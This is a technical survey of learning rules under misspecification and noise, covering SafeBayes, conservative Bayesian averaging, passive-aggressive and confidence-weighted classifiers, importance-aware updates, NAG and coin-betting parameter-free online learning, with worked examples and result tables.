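Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features plus random noise. There were 50 features, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner averaged over 51 models, which used the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all 50 features. Every model assumed the noise had the same variance at every data point.

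In one version of the experiment, the noise really was constant, with a variance of 1/40. In the other, the researchers tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they set all the features and the outcome to zero. On tails, they generated an ordinary point with a noise variance of 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. The zero points lie exactly on the correct regression line, so they look harmless. The model with four features still gave the best predictions, and only the assumption of constant noise was wrong.

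Standard Bayesian averaging did very well on the first kind of data. On the second, its squared error was about three times that of the best model until about 100 observations. It gave high weight to models with far too many features, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered later, but this took much longer with 100 candidate features. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many features, though they haven't proved this for regression.

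The failure comes from the averaged forecast. A model with many features can fit the first few dozen points almost perfectly, so its estimate of the noise is very low. Its feature weights are wrong, but they don't affect the forecast at the zero points, where every feature is zero. The forecast there is correct and very confident, so its log loss is extremely low on half the data. Elsewhere the forecast is inaccurate, but uncertainty about the feature weights makes it less confident, so the log loss is only moderately worse. The averaged forecast therefore had a lower log loss than the best single model but a much higher squared error. By about the 90th observation, its lead in log loss was so large that its probability under the learner's own prior was below $e^{-30}$.

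Mixing models is not harmful in itself. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Duchi, Marsden and Valiant, 2021) studies learners that must forecast with a single member of a family of models. In problems such as logistic regression, until the number of observations $n$ is very large, their regret can be at least of order $\sqrt{\gamma n}$, where $\gamma$ measures how far the truth is from the family. Exponential weights over the whole family keeps regret to order $d\ln n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, however wrong the family is. This regret is measured in the loss the learner updates on, whereas in the regression experiment the learner updated on log loss and the researchers judged it on squared error.

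Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted them would probably have chosen another model. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly zero. Other standard methods for choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems. It is still unclear how often real data cause this kind of failure.

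### SafeBayes

A learning rate of about 0.4 repaired the predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen found it with SafeBayes, a procedure that Grünwald had introduced in 2012:

1. List some candidate rates. The experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 21% below the last.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the posterior from the earlier observations at that rate.
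3. Score the rate by the log loss to expect from drawing one model at random from that posterior and forecasting with it alone.
4. Add up the scores and choose the rate with the lowest total, or the highest such rate if there is a tie.

The third step is important because scoring the averaged forecast instead, the natural Bayesian choice, leads to a rate near 1. The averaged forecast gains from mixing bad models. A model drawn at random can't gain in this way, since no single model has a lower expected log loss than the best one. A low score therefore means that most of the weight is on good models. In linear regression, a single model with nearly the lowest log loss also has nearly the lowest squared error. The scores for the averaged forecast and the randomly drawn model differ by the mixability gap, which AdaHedge uses to set its rate.

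For the fair coin with equal weights on the two models, the averaged forecast has a log loss of 0.69, while a model drawn at random has an expected log loss of 0.92.

With the wrong model, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as with the correct one to reach the same accuracy. That is about as good as possible, since half the observations carried almost no information. With the correct model, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment, but better in a variant with a single 50-feature model, because the prior there allowed for much larger feature weights than the true ones.

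The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes requires a limit on how much the models' probabilities for an outcome can differ. Regression with normally distributed noise does not satisfy this requirement, so the evidence for SafeBayes in that setting is experimental. Other methods choose η to make intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin, in which no method handled severe misspecification in every case.

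### When the rate hardly affects predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior has concentrated around one parameter value, all learning rates η within a fixed range give nearly the same predictions, even if the model is wrong. For example, a learner that starts from a flat prior and estimates the mean of normally distributed data with variance 1 centres its prediction on the sample average at every rate. After n observations, the variance of its prediction is $1+1/(\eta n)$, which for n = 100 is 1.01 at η = 1 and 1.02 at η = 0.5.

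This is compatible with the regression experiment, where the posterior had not concentrated when the predictions were bad. McLatchie and colleagues also find that the rate η matters in small samples. But their result implies that lowering η won't fix badly calibrated forecasts in a large sample if even the best model in the set produces them.

### Averaging old and new beliefs

A learner can also update less by averaging. If $q_t$ stands for the current weights and $B(q_t,y_t)$ for the weights that Bayes' rule would give after the next outcome, the new weights are

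$$q_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,q_t+\lambda\,B(q_t,y_t)$$

with λ between 0 and 1. No model can lose more than a fraction λ of its weight in one round.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, call this learner a "conservative" Bayesian. They assume a finite set of models and independent draws from a fixed distribution. They prove that if λ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$, the forecast converges to the best mixture of the models, measured by log loss. On the fair coin it converges to 0.5, the true probability. With a constant λ the forecast keeps fluctuating, but if λ is small it stays near the best mixture most of the time.

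Lowering η does not have this effect. If one model has a lower expected log loss than its rivals, its lead keeps growing, and with any fixed η > 0 it eventually gets nearly all the weight. Bervoets and colleagues show that a learner with fixed η has the same limit as standard Bayes, so underreaction alone doesn't explain the advantage of averaging.

Better forecasts don't always mean better beliefs about the underlying state of the world. In one example, a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but the learner thinks it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% in the other. Standard Bayes becomes certain of the wrong state, while the conservative learner ends up giving the true state a probability of 7/24. With the two percentages swapped, standard Bayes becomes certain of the true state, while the conservative learner gives it a probability of only 17/24.

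### Traders with different learning rules

Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, analyses the averaging rule with a constant λ and proves that on every sequence its total log loss exceeds that of standard Bayes by at most

$$\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest starting weight. For two equally weighted models and λ = 0.1, this is 6.9, however long the run. If the truth is a mixture of the models but not one of them, the averaging rule has a lower average log loss than standard Bayes for every small enough λ.

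Massari applies this to financial markets, where economists have long argued that Bayesian traders drive out the rest. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a simple market to explain the link between wealth and log loss. Each possible outcome has its own asset, and in each round only the asset for the actual outcome pays. A trader who wants their wealth to grow fastest divides it among the assets in proportion to the probabilities they give the outcomes. After each round, the ratio of two such traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. If one trader's total log loss exceeds the other's by an amount that grows without limit, that trader's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero.

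Easley and colleagues prove that a trader whose regret grows only as $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds is still driven out by a Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth. The trader's average regret goes to zero, but their total regret keeps growing, while the Bayesian's expected regret stays constant. A Bayesian who spreads the prior over a continuous range of models also has regret of order $\ln T$, so the advantage comes from having a finite list that includes the truth, not from Bayes' rule alone. If the truth is missing from the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to $T$, and any trader whose regret grows more slowly eventually drives them out. Tiny random errors in how the Bayesian weighs old beliefs against new data have a similar effect, because the beliefs then fail to converge.

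The table applies these results to the coin. It gives each trader's total log loss after $T$ flips, minus that of someone who knows the coin's true probability. The $0.01T$ figure is a rough calculation.

| Trader | Fair coin | Coin that lands heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with models 0.2 and 0.8 | About $0.22T$ | At most 0.7 |
| Averaging rule with the same models, λ = 0.1 | About $0.01T$ | At most 6.9 |
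| Bayesian with models 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | At most 1.1 | At most 1.1 |
| Learner with low regret and no list of models | Order $\ln T$ | Order $\ln T$ |

Massari compares the first two traders, who have the same list. The averaging rule wins easily on the fair coin. On the other coin it survives, but it may have only a thousandth of the Bayesian's wealth if they started equal. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the best mixture would be the 0.8 model alone, and averaging would gain nothing in the long run. Easley and colleagues compare Bayesians with learners that need no list, so their result depends on whether the list contains the truth. If the list contains a model close to the truth, the Bayesian can stay ahead for a long time. A Bayesian whose closest model to a fair coin is 0.51 loses only 0.0002 extra per flip, and would stay ahead of a trader with an excess loss of $\frac12\ln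 T$ for about 25,000 flips.

### The price of guarding against weak evidence

A learner may also know what the evidence points to but not how reliable it is. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a choice between two equally likely states. Each signal points to the true state with a fixed but unknown probability of at least one half. The learner picks a rule for forming beliefs that minimises its worst-case expected regret against an oracle that knows this probability.

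After a single signal, the best rule assigns a probability of 0.75 to the state the signal indicates, which is an overreaction if signals are right only 60% of the time. With many signals, the worst case is a source that is either useless or only slightly informative, with an advantage over chance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ signals. The rule therefore treats a large body of evidence as weaker than it probably is.

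If the source is informative and its reliability $p$ stays fixed, the learner still finds the truth. Its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-3.2(2p-1)\sqrt n}$, while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in $n$. For signals that are right 60% of the time, the exponents are both about −20 after around 1,000 signals, but after 10,000 they are about −64 for the learner and −204 for the oracle. At that reliability, the difference between the two rates becomes important only when both errors are negligible. How much worse the learner does in smaller samples depends on constants that the theorem does not give.

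## Classifiers that correct each error in full

When a passive-aggressive classifier gets an example wrong, or only barely right, it changes its weights enough to get that example clearly right. A conservative Bayesian would move only part of the way towards what the example suggests. Full correction works very well on clean data, but it means that a single wrong label can change the weights a great deal.

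Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, set out the method for examples that belong to one of two classes, such as spam ($y=+1$) and legitimate mail ($y=-1$). Like the perceptron, the classifier scores each example by a weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot x$, and the sign of this score is its prediction. The margin, $y(w\cdot x)$, is positive if the prediction is right, and the classifier aims for a margin of at least 1. Its loss is the shortfall, known as the hinge loss:

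$$\ell=\max(0,\;1-y(w\cdot x))$$

### The smallest step that fixes the example

If the loss is zero, the classifier does nothing, which is the passive part. Otherwise it looks for the weights $w'$ closest to $w$ that give this example a loss of zero. Only movement along $x$ changes the score of $x$, so the shortest step has the form

$$w'=w+\tau\,y\,x$$

for some number τ. This step raises the margin by $\tau\|x\|^2$, where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared features. The margin has to rise by exactly ℓ, so

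$$\tau=\frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2}$$

These classifiers have no learning rate to choose. Kivinen and Warmuth's updates balance the loss on the latest example against the distance from the old weights, whereas these classifiers correct the latest error in full, however far the weights must move.

Data are separable if some fixed weights $u$ classify every example with a margin of at least 1. In that case, the classifier's squared losses add up to at most $\|u\|^2R^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier makes at most $\|u\|^2R^2$ mistakes, however long the stream.

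Suppose a legitimate message contains four words, each with a weight of −0.5. Its score is −2, so the classifier correctly treats it as legitimate, but a user accidentally marks it as spam. The loss is 3 and $\|x\|^2$ is 4, so τ is 0.75 and the weight of each word rises to +0.25, which counts toward spam. The next legitimate message with two of these words and two unfamiliar ones scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder.

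The damage is greatest where the classifier had learned the most. If each of the four weights had been −2.5 instead of −0.5, each would have moved by 2.75 and still ended at +0.25.

### Two softer versions

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues give two versions that can leave an example partly uncorrected. PA-I minimises $\frac12\|w'-w\|^2+C\ell(w')$, and PA-II does the same with the squared loss. The steps become

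$$\tau=\min\Big(C,\frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2}\Big)\ \text{for PA-I},\qquad \tau=\frac{\ell}{\|x\|^2+1/(2C)}\ \text{for PA-II.}$$

A larger $C$ makes both more aggressive. The table shows the effect of the mislabelled message.

| Rule | Step τ | Weight of each word afterwards | Score of the message afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| PA-I, C = 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.6 |
| PA-II, C = 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.67 |

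With either softer version, the classifier still labels the message as legitimate. PA-I caps the step, however large the loss. PA-II only scales the step down, so a large enough loss can still move the weights a long way.

The price of a small $C$ is slow learning. If fixed weights $u$ have a total hinge loss of $L^*$ on the stream, PA-I makes at most

$$\max\Big(R^2,\frac1C\Big)\big(\|u\|^2+2CL^*\big)$$

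mistakes. With $R^2=4$, $\|u\|^2=10$ and $L^*=100$, this comes to 240 at C = 0.25, 1,200 at C = 0.01 and 8,040 at C = 10. For PA-II, the value of $C$ with the best guarantee falls as the squared losses of $u$ grow, so noisier data call for gentler updates.

In simulations with 4,000 examples, Crammer, Dekel and colleagues flipped labels at random with probabilities of up to 0.3. All three versions made a similar number of errors when there was little noise, but the two softer ones, with C = 0.001, made fewer when there was a lot. In another test, with 10,000 examples and 2% of labels flipped, the error rate fell much faster at first with C = 100 than with C = 0.001, but ended higher.

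### A variance for every weight

The passive-aggressive step treats a word that has appeared in 1,000 messages like one that has appeared twice. Confidence-weighted learning, which Mark Dredze, Koby Crammer and Fernando Pereira introduced in 2008, keeps two numbers for each weight: an average $w_i$ and a variance $v_i$. A small variance means that the classifier is sure of the weight. (A fuller version also records how the uncertainties of different weights are related.)

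The score of an example is then uncertain too, with variance $s^2=\sum_i v_ix_i^2$. After each example, the classifier makes the smallest change, measured by relative entropy, that gives the correct label a set probability, for instance 90%. For normally distributed weights, this means that the new average weights and the new standard deviation of the score, $s'$, must satisfy

$$y(w'\cdot x)\ge\varphi s'$$

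where φ is 1.28 for a probability of 90%. The average weights change by

$$w'_i=w_i+\alpha\,y\,v_i\,x_i$$

with α just large enough to meet the demand. Uncertain weights therefore move further than well-established ones. The classifier can also meet part of the demand by reducing the variances, since a smaller $s'$ requires a smaller margin.

On separable data, some set of weights can satisfy every example. If two identical messages have opposite labels, no weights can satisfy both, but the rule still changes the weights to fit each in turn. Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze point out in *Adaptive Regularization of Weight Vectors* that a wrong label both forces a drastic change in the weights and makes the classifier more confident in the new ones.

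For example, suppose a message contains a single word whose weight has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.1, and a user mislabels the message as spam. To give this label a probability of 90%, the rule moves the mean to +0.09 and cuts the variance to 0.005. If the same message then arrives with the correct label, the mean only returns to −0.03. It has the right sign again but has lost nearly all its original magnitude, and the lower variance slows its recovery.

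### A penalty instead of a demand

Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze replaced the demand with a penalty in an algorithm called AROW, short for adaptive regularization of weights. It minimises

$$D+\frac{1}{2r}\ell(w')^2+\frac{1}{2r}(s')^2$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between the new and old distributions of the weights. The first term preserves what the classifier has learned, the second favours getting the latest example right, and the third makes the classifier more confident as it sees more data. A larger $r$ gives smaller updates. If the loss is positive, the changes are

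$$w'_i=w_i+\frac{\ell}{s^2+r}\,y\,v_i\,x_i,\qquad \frac{1}{v'_i}=\frac{1}{v_i}+\frac{x_i^2}{r}$$

In the single-word example with r = 1, the mislabelled message moves the weight from −1 to −0.82 and the variance from 0.1 to 0.091. If all the variances stayed at 1, the step would equal PA-II's with $r=1/(2C)$.

AROW's mistake bound does not require separable data. However, the bound depends on how many updates the algorithm makes during the run, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. AROW's variances never increase, as in its predecessor, so a classifier that has seen a lot of data adapts slowly. This is a drawback if the meaning of a word changes.

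### Tests with flipped labels

*Exact Soft Confidence-Weighted Learning* (Wang, Zhao and Hoi, 2012) compared the two methods on artificial data with 5,000 examples and 20 features, averaging over 20 random orders. *PhishDef* (Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos, 2010) tested them on about 8,200 web addresses, half from phishing sites, using only the text of each address. It illustrates the risk with whitehouse.gov. If someone reports that address as malicious, a confidence-weighted classifier may become much more likely to classify any address ending in .gov as malicious.

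| Data | Labels flipped | Error of confidence-weighted learning | Error of AROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | None | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Artificial | 10% | 29.3% | 13.3% |
| Web addresses | None | 3.75% | 3.45% |
| Web addresses | 5–10% | Higher than AROW's | About 5% |
| Web addresses | 10–30% | Higher than AROW's | Below 10% |
| Web addresses | 45% | Higher than AROW's | About 14% |

On the artificial data, flipping a tenth of the labels multiplied the error of confidence-weighted learning by 17. This result is not directly comparable with those on web addresses, because the two tests probably counted errors differently. In the artificial test, the classifiers were probably scored against the flipped labels, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 10%, and AROW would be only about three points above that minimum. In the web address test, the researchers must have counted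 errors against the correct labels, because an error of 14% would otherwise be impossible with 45% of labels flipped. Le and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods on web addresses widened as the noise increased.

Correcting each error in full often helps when the labels are clean. Le and colleagues tried four other combinations of malicious and legitimate addresses, and confidence-weighted learning made fewer errors than AROW on all four.

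The broadest comparison comes from Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze, who ranked four algorithms on each of more than 100 classification tasks involving text and handwritten digits, with 1 as the best rank. The table leaves out the fourth algorithm, a second-order version of the perceptron, which ranked close to last throughout.

| Labels flipped | AROW, average rank | Confidence-weighted | Passive-aggressive |
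|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 1.63 | 2.95 |
| 5% | 1.44 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| 10% | 1.38 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 15% | 1.42 | 2.08 | 2.61 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.42 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 2.76 | 2.08 |

At 20% noise, confidence-weighted learning fell below the simpler passive-aggressive method in rank, so at that noise level its extra information about each weight hurt more than it helped. The ranks don't show how much the errors differed.

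### What later versions kept

Researchers later kept the variances but sought better ways to relax the requirement that each update correct the error in full. Wang and colleagues argue that AROW lost a useful property of confidence-weighted learning, which requires a larger margin when the score is uncertain, because AROW always uses a target margin of 1. Their method, soft confidence-weighted learning, restores the variable margin and caps the step α at $C$, just as PA-I caps τ.

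On the artificial data, this version had an error rate of 1.8% without noise and 13.5% with 10% of labels flipped, close to the better of the two older methods each time. On a large set of real forest cover data with no added noise, its error rate was 23.3%, compared with 24.3% for AROW and 40.5% for the original. It also updated on fewer than half as many examples as AROW, which saves computing time. Wang and colleagues chose every method's settings by cross-validation, so the comparison doesn't show how each would do with poorly chosen settings.

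Lee and Crammer took the opposite approach in *Learning via Gaussian Herding*. Their method, NHERD, shrinks variances faster than AROW does. It generally had a lower test error than AROW across 155 data sets, and its advantage grew with label noise. But Wang and colleagues found it much worse than AROW on their artificial data, where its error rates were 12.0% without noise and 20.8% with it. The results may differ because Lee and Crammer measured accuracy after training, with up to 20 passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues counted every mistake during a single pass.

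### Examples that count many times

A large importance weight $h$ can also cause an excessive update, because the learner treats the example as $h$ identical examples. Such weights are common in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request. If it requests a label with probability 0.1, it gives that example a weight of 10 to account for similar ones that it skipped.

The usual method multiplies the gradient by $h$. Take a prediction $p=w\cdot x$ with the loss $\frac12(p-y)^2$, where $y$ can now be any number. The step is $w'=w-h\eta(p-y)x$, so the new error is

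$$p'-y=(1-h\eta\|x\|^2)(p-y)$$

If $\eta\|x\|^2=0.5$, an update on an example with an importance of 1 halves the error. At an importance of 10, a single update multiplies the error by 1 − 5 = −4, so the prediction overshoots the label and ends up four times as far away on the other side. Ten separate updates would have shrunk the error to about a thousandth of its original size. The single update overshoots because it uses the starting gradient for the whole step, when the gradient should shrink as the prediction approaches the label.

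Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, divide the step into $n$ smaller ones and recompute the gradient after each. Every small step multiplies the error by $1-h\eta\|x\|^2/n$. As $n$ grows without limit, the combined factor becomes

$$\Big(1-\frac{h\eta\|x\|^2}{n}\Big)^n\to e^{-h\eta\|x\|^2}$$

which is $e^{-5}=0.007$ in the example. The learner doesn't have to carry out the small steps, because a single formula gives the same result:

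$$w'=w-\frac{p-y}{\|x\|^2}\big(1-e^{-h\eta\|x\|^2}\big)x$$

An older alternative is the implicit update, which finds the exact minimum of $\frac12\|w'-w\|^2+h\eta\cdot\frac12(w'\cdot x-y)^2$. This is the kind of exact calculation that Kivinen and Warmuth thought might prevent overreactions. At the minimum, $w'=w-h\eta(p'-y)x$, with the new error on the right-hand side in place of the old one. Multiplying by $x$ and solving gives

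$$p'-y=\frac{p-y}{1+h\eta\|x\|^2}$$

The table shows what each method multiplies the error by when $\eta\|x\|^2=0.5$.

| Importance | Multiplied gradient | Separate updates | Importance-aware update | Implicit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Neither of the last two methods can overshoot, but only the importance-aware update gives the same result for one example of importance 10 as for two copies of it with importance 5. For the hinge loss, both methods are the same as the PA-I step with $C=h\eta$, which becomes the full passive-aggressive correction at high importance.

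The importance-aware update prevents overshooting, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels. If the example with importance 10 has a wrong label, the update moves the prediction 99.3% of the way to that label.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Karampatziakis and Langford tested the updates on four text classification data sets, making one pass through each. They tried 198 learning rate schedules and counted how many came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy. Every example had an importance of 1, as in ordinary online learning. The figures are averages over the four data sets.

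| Loss | Schedules close to the best, importance-aware update | Schedules close to the best, ordinary gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 30.6% | 3.1% |
| Hinge | 33.7% | 3.9% |
| Absolute | 36.1% | 5.3% |
| Logistic | 10.9% | 5.0% |

For squared loss, about 60 of the 198 learning-rate schedules worked well with the new update, and about six worked well with the old one. The choice of schedules partly explains this difference, because it favours a method that cannot overshoot. The starting rates ranged from roughly the rate at which one gradient step hits the label exactly to about 1,000 times that rate.

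The best accuracy barely changed. With squared loss, the ordinary step reached 97.56% on a spam data set and the alternative reached 97.61%. On a set of web pages, the figures were 99.22% and 98.96%. The ordinary step did better on the web pages with all four losses, which Karampatziakis and Langford attribute to a difference between the training and test data. The main benefit of the alternative is therefore that it needs much less tuning to get a good result.

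The gain was larger in active learning, where high importance weights are unavoidable. Both alternatives reached a given accuracy with fewer labels than multiplying the gradient did. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, but with the multiplied gradient it sometimes required more than ordinary learning.

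## Wrong scales, outliers and unbounded parameters

Even an update that cannot overshoot needs a learning rate, and the right rate depends on how large the gradients are. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of online gradient descent with a constant η is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|^2$$

where $D$ is the width of the permitted set. If no gradient is larger than $G$, the rate $D/(G\sqrt T)$ limits the regret to $DG\sqrt T$. Suppose someone sets the rate for $G=1$. If the gradients actually have size 10, the bound is $50.5\,D\sqrt T$, compared with $10\,D\sqrt T$ at the right rate. If they have size 0.1, it is $0.505\,D\sqrt T$ instead of $0.1\,D\sqrt T$. A tenfold mistake in either direction makes the guarantee about five times worse, and with no limit on the gradients there is no guarantee at all.

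A badly chosen step size $\eta$ does harm even in simple cases. If the best parameter lies just above 0 and the loss is $G$ times the distance from it, a learner that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and $G\eta$ forever. If the best parameter is at the far end of the permitted set, the same learner moves towards it by only $G\eta$ per round.

### One rate for many features

The same learning rate can be too high for some weights and too low for others. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (Streeter and McMahan, 2010) describes a search engine that predicts whether users will click on an ad, with a separate weight for each search query. A high rate makes the weights of popular queries swing wildly, but a low rate leaves the weights of rare queries near zero, and these are so numerous that neglecting them adds a lot of regret.

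They prove that on some problems of this kind, gradient descent with one rate for all features has regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$, while separate rates keep it to order $\sqrt T$. Suppose one feature appears in a billion rounds, with its best weight close to the starting value, and then 1,000 other features appear for 1,000 rounds each, with their best weights at the far end of the range. In this version of their construction, every fixed common rate gives regret of at least 500,000, while separate rates give at most 95,000. This is consistent with the usual $DG\sqrt T$ bound because every extra feature makes $D$ larger.

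In Streeter and McMahan's method, the rate for a feature depends on the width $D_i$ of the range allowed for its weight and on the gradients $g_{1,i},g_{2,i},\dots$ that the feature has produced so far:

$$\eta_{t,i}=D_i\Big/\sqrt{g_{1,i}^2+g_{2,i}^2+\dots+g_{t,i}^2}$$

A feature's learning rate falls only when that feature produces a gradient. If all gradients have the same size, a query seen ten times has a rate 1,000 times as high as one seen ten million times. The resulting regret bound is at most $\sqrt2$ times the best bound possible with non-increasing rates chosen for each feature in hindsight. AdaGrad uses the same kind of rates.

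### Acres and square feet

Separate rates don't fully solve the problem of units. *Normalized online learning* (Ross, Mineiro and Langford, 2014) gives the example of predicting house prices from land area, which a data set might record in acres or in square feet. An acre is 43,560 square feet. With squared loss, a gradient step changes the prediction in proportion to the square of the feature's value, so switching from acres to square feet makes the change about 1.9 billion times larger.

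AdaGrad divides each gradient by the size of past gradients, so its steps in the weight are the same size whether area is measured in acres or square feet. But the ideal weight is 43,560 times smaller for square feet, because it is a price per unit of area. After a switch from acres to square feet, AdaGrad's steps are therefore 43,560 times too large unless someone lowers η. AdaHedge is unaffected by a change of units that multiplies all losses by the same factor, but here each feature can have its own unit.

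Ross and colleagues correct for the remaining factor in an algorithm called NAG, short for normalized adaptive gradient:

1. For each feature, NAG records the largest absolute value so far, $s_i$. When a larger value arrives, it shrinks the weight in proportion, since earlier steps assumed too small a scale.
2. It makes its prediction and computes the gradient.
3. It changes each weight by η times AdaGrad's step divided by $s_i$. A factor common to all features keeps the typical change in the prediction the same however many features are active.

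They compared NAG with AdaGrad on six data sets, using the best learning rate in hindsight for each method. The table shows four of the data sets. The loss is the error rate for the first two and a scaled squared error for the others. For the last column, they first divided every feature by its largest value.

| Data | Range of feature scales | Best η, NAG | Best η, AdaGrad | Loss, NAG | Loss, AdaGrad | Loss, AdaGrad on rescaled data |
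|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 31 to 102,127 | 0.55 | 0.000055 | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Forest cover | 1 to 7,173 | 1.5 | 0.00000056 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| CT scans | 0.158 to 1 | 2.7 | 0.022 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| Songs | 60 to 65,735 | 9.0 | 0.00000055 | 0.0110 | 0.0130 | 0.0108 |

Rescaling the data beforehand works just as well, but an online learner can't do that because it hasn't seen the data yet. NAG also makes the learning rate η easier to choose. Its best rates on the six data sets ranged from 0.2 to 9, a factor of 45, while AdaGrad's varied by a factor of 40,000.

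NAG is weakest when a feature's early values are unrepresentatively small. If Δ is the ratio of a feature's largest value to its first non-zero value, the regret bound for that feature contains the factor $(1+6\Delta+\Delta^2)/(2\sqrt2)$, which is 6 for Δ = 2 but about 3,750 for Δ = 100. A single faulty reading 1,000 times too large also divides the feature's weight and all its later steps by 1,000. Ross and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the root mean square of the values instead of the maximum. It reduced the error on space shuttle data from 0.036 to 0.026 but did slightly worse on the song data.

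NAG still has a learning rate, but *Adaptive scale-invariant online algorithms for learning linear models* (2019) presents two later algorithms that need no tuning. Their regret bounds match those of gradient descent with the best separate learning rate for each feature, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Learning as betting

The best learning rate also depends on how far the best parameters are from the starting point, and in many problems that distance has no known limit. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, remove the learning rate by treating learning as a series of bets. Theorists call such algorithms parameter-free because they have no learning rate to tune.

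Take a learner with one parameter $w$ and gradients between −1 and 1. It starts with some imaginary money, and in each round it bets on the sign of the next gradient. Its parameter is its bet, a fraction $\beta_t$ of its current wealth:

$$w_t=\beta_t\,W_{t-1},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-g_tw_t=W_{t-1}(1-g_t\beta_t)$$

A negative gradient means a larger $w$ would have been better, so a learner with a positive $w$ wins money. The simplest rule for the fraction is to add up all past gradients, reverse the sign and divide by $t$. It is called the KT bettor because Orabona and Pál base it on an estimator by Krichevsky and Trofimov.

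Suppose the best parameter is 100 and every gradient is −1 until the learner reaches it. Over $T=10{,}000$ rounds, gradient descent with the standard rate of $1/\sqrt T=0.01$ would need every round to get there. A KT bettor that starts with a wealth of 1 plays 0, 0.5, 1, 1.9, 3.5 and so on, and passes 100 in round 11.

For every comparison point $u$, the KT bettor's regret is at most of order

$$\|u\|\sqrt{T\ln(1+\|u\|T)}$$

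Gradient descent with a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ has a bound of order $(1+\|u\|^2)\sqrt T$, which is much worse for distant points. The KT bettor never stakes more than it has, so it can lose at most its starting money, even if the starting point was already the best choice.

*Conic-Lifting for Learning-rate-free Convex Optimization* (Grand-Clément, Kwon and Orabona, 2026) recovers the KT bettor exactly from a more general construction. The construction adds one coordinate to the parameters and treats every positive multiple of $(x,1)$ as the same decision $x$. The regret bound can then be based on whichever multiple gives the best result, so there is no learning rate to tune. The construction also yields algorithms for parameters restricted to any closed convex set.

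### One gradient larger than promised

The bettor's safety depends on the promise that no gradient exceeds 1. Suppose it has a wealth of 100, stakes half of it, and then receives a losing gradient of size 5. Its wealth is multiplied by

$$1-0.5\times5=-1.5$$

which leaves it 150 in debt. What happens next is worse. If this was round 22, after 16 wins and 5 losses of size 1, the evidence still favours a positive parameter, and the rule stakes 26% of the wealth on it. But 26% of −150 is −39, so the parameter has the wrong sign. If the next gradient again favours a positive parameter, the debt grows to 189. Every further gradient that confirms the original direction now pushes the learner the other way.

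A learner that does not know how large the gradients will be cannot avoid some penalty. *Online Convex Optimization with Unconstrained Domains and Losses* (Cutkosky and Boahen, 2017) proves this with an adversary that sends gradients of −1 until the parameter passes an exponentially large threshold. If the parameter never passes it, the learner has enormous regret against a point beyond the threshold. If it does, the adversary sends one gradient of size $2T$, which causes an enormous loss in that round. An algorithm whose regret against a point $u$ grows only slightly faster than $\|u\|$ must therefore risk a penalty that is exponential in nearly $\sqrt T$.

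Their algorithm, RescaledExp, restarts with a new estimate whenever a gradient is more than twice its current estimate of the maximum. For long runs, its bound contains the factor $e^{8r^2}$, where $r$ is the largest ratio of any gradient to the largest one before it. At $r=2$ this factor is about $8\times10^{13}$, which makes the guarantee useless. However, ordinary data rarely resemble the adversary's, and in tests on eight classification data sets RescaledExp did well without tuning, although it was not the best on all of them.

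Later algorithms avoid the exponential penalty by allowing regret to grow faster with $\|u\|$. Cutkosky (2019), in *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning*, reduced the penalty to order $G\|u\|^3$. Cutkosky and Mhammedi (2024), in *Fully Unconstrained Online Learning*, achieve a regret of order

$$G\|u\|\sqrt T+\|u\|^2+G^2$$

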